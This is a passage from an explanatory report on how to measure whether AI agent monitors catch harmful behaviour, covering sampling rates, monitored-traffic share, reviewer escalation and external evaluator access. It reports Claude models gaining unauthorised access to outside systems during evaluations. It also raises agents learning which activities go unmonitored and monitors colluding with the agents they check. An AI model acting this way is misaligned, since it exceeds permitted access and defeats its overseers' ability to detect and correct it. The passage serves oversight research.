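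By the same arithmetic, up to about 1,500 harmful transcripts could exist even if the sample turns up none and the monitor recognises every harmful transcript it reads. A 0.2% sample is adequate for measuring common behaviour. If 1% of a million transcripts showed some minor fault, the sample would contain about 20 examples. But it would almost certainly miss an incident confined to a few transcripts.

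#### How Anthropic found the incidents

In these incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic identified three of them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. A 0.2% sample of that many transcripts would contain about 280. If each incident had occupied a single transcript, the sample would have had a 0.6% chance of including at least one of the three.

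The targeted scan was much more effective but incomplete. Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed this in August while collecting transcripts for METR, scanned the missing set and found a fourth incident, from January. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is therefore not a reliable rate, even for evaluations with internet access. The missed transcripts had no chance of being reviewed, so no weighting of the first three incidents could have revealed the fourth.

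In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote that the earliest of the first three incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents. The sampling rate supports this for small incidents, but we can infer little from it about the monitor's recall on the transcripts it reads.

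### The monitored share

Recall usually refers to cases that the monitor examines. To find the share of all harmful cases that it flags, an evaluator has to include the traffic it never reads:

overall recall = share of harmful cases in monitored traffic × recall on monitored traffic

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise by one employee each from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. They had access to OpenAI's code, monitor settings and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen staff. One of their main aims was to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), METR put the share at roughly 75% to 94% of certain internal agent traffic. The estimate covers traffic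 that was eligible for monitoring and describes the system up to 21 July, before the expansion.

Even a perfect monitor could not catch more than the harm that occurs in monitored traffic. If harmful cases are equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic, a monitor with 80% recall catches between 60% and 75% of them overall. If harmful cases are k times as common in the unmonitored part and the monitored share of traffic is c, the share of harmful cases in monitored traffic is

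c ÷ (c + k × (1 − c))

The table applies this to a monitor with 80% recall.

| Harm in unmonitored traffic, compared with monitored | Overall recall if 75% is monitored | Overall recall if 94% is monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Half as common | 69% | 78% |
| Equally common | 60% | 75% |
| Twice as common | 48% | 71% |
| Ten times as common | 18% | 49% |

The first row is plausible if a developer leaves only low-risk work unmonitored. The last two rows could apply if unusual setups are both harder to monitor and more dangerous, or if agents learn which activities nobody monitors. The gap in coverage matters most when the monitor is good, because improving the monitor cannot reveal harm in traffic it never receives.

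A monitored share also needs a clear denominator. In March, OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was not covered by its monitor. METR's lower figure may not contradict this, because it refers to different traffic and a later period. Other statements give no figure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, states that the company now monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. Anthropic states that it monitors most high-risk internal use, according to Diario TI, but does not publish percentages. "Most" could mean 51% or 99%, and the highest possible recall varies accordingly.

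#### Losses after the flag

Not every flag leads to action. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that developers report the monitored share for each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks (planted cases) that the monitor sends to human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. Multiplying the three gives an estimate of the share of attacks that lead to a response.

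Suppose a developer monitors 94% of traffic, the monitor sends 80% of the attacks in that traffic to reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 55% of those, as the auditors did in the sabotage study by Shenoy and colleagues. Only 41% of attacks would lead to a response, although the developer could truthfully report a monitored share of 94% or a recall of 80% in a system document. This calculation assumes that attacks are as common in unmonitored traffic as in monitored traffic. GovAI also stresses that the shares of attacks flagged by the monitor and recognised by reviewers are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

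GovAI also recommends reporting the time between an attack and its detection. For planted attacks, the developer knows when each one started and can include those the monitor never catches. It could report, for example, that the monitor caught 60% within an hour and 75% within a week. This avoids the bias in detection times from known incidents.

### Detection claims for outside evaluators to test

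Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they verify or falsify specific safety claims the developer makes. In November, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) applied this approach to monitors in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*. Their proposal contains six detection claims, including three about coverage (the reach of the monitoring), capability and trust. The table pairs these three with data that could test them.

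| Claim | Data that could test it |
|---|---|
| Coverage: monitors operate in all internal deployment contexts | A complete list of agent runs from computing or billing records, matched to the monitor's own records |
| Capability: if a rogue internal deployment occurred, monitors would detect it | Results on hard planted cases by kind, and human labels for a random sample of unflagged traffic |
| Trust: the developer can trust the monitors themselves | Verdicts from several different monitors on the same cases, with human labels where they disagree |

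The coverage claim is the easiest to test statistically. An evaluator can draw runs at random from the computing records and check whether the monitor received each one. If it received all of 299 runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that less than 1% of runs are unmonitored. This test needs no harmful cases or difficult judgements, but the list of runs has to come from a source other than the monitoring system, because that system's own list would omit the unmonitored runs.

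Testing the capability claim involves all the difficulties of estimating recall. A rogue internal deployment is, roughly, an AI system operating inside the company but outside its developers' control. Evaluators are unlikely to find enough real examples, so they would have to rely mostly on planted cases.

The trust claim matters because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Such a monitor might share the blind spots of the agent it checks, or deliberately let the agent's misconduct pass. An evaluator could give the same harmful transcripts to the current monitor, an older model and another company's model. The claim would be less credible if the current monitor passed many transcripts that the others flagged and people confirmed as harmful. Agreement among the three would be weaker evidence for the claim, because they may all make the same mistakes. A monitor might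 also behave differently if it recognised the test.

In October, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that developers must be able to make, one of which is that a model never attempted subversion during internal deployment. Monitoring cannot establish this unless it catches every attempt. If monitors had a 60% chance of detecting each attempt and found none, up to three independent attempts would still be plausible at 95% confidence. The developer could support an upper limit on the number of attempts, but only after measuring the monitors' overall recall.

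#### What the first evaluators can see

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including Apollo and METR. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms. Apollo gets access to monitoring systems and flagged behaviours, along with selected models and training data. Flagged behaviours include true and false positives but no missed cases, so Apollo would need planted cases or unflagged transcripts to estimate recall. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the monitors may have missed. It can sample records of the model's activity during that run and compare them with the monitoring records, which could provide the missing data on unflagged cases for that run.

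Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticised the limits on assessors' access in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Limits on talking to staff also affect measurement, because these conversations are another way an evaluator might learn of cases that the monitor missed.

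Even with full access to the records, METR could miss many cases in a large run if it read only a sample. If the run produced ten million unflagged records and METR found no misbehaviour in a random 3,000, up to 10,000 missed cases would still be plausible by the rule of three.
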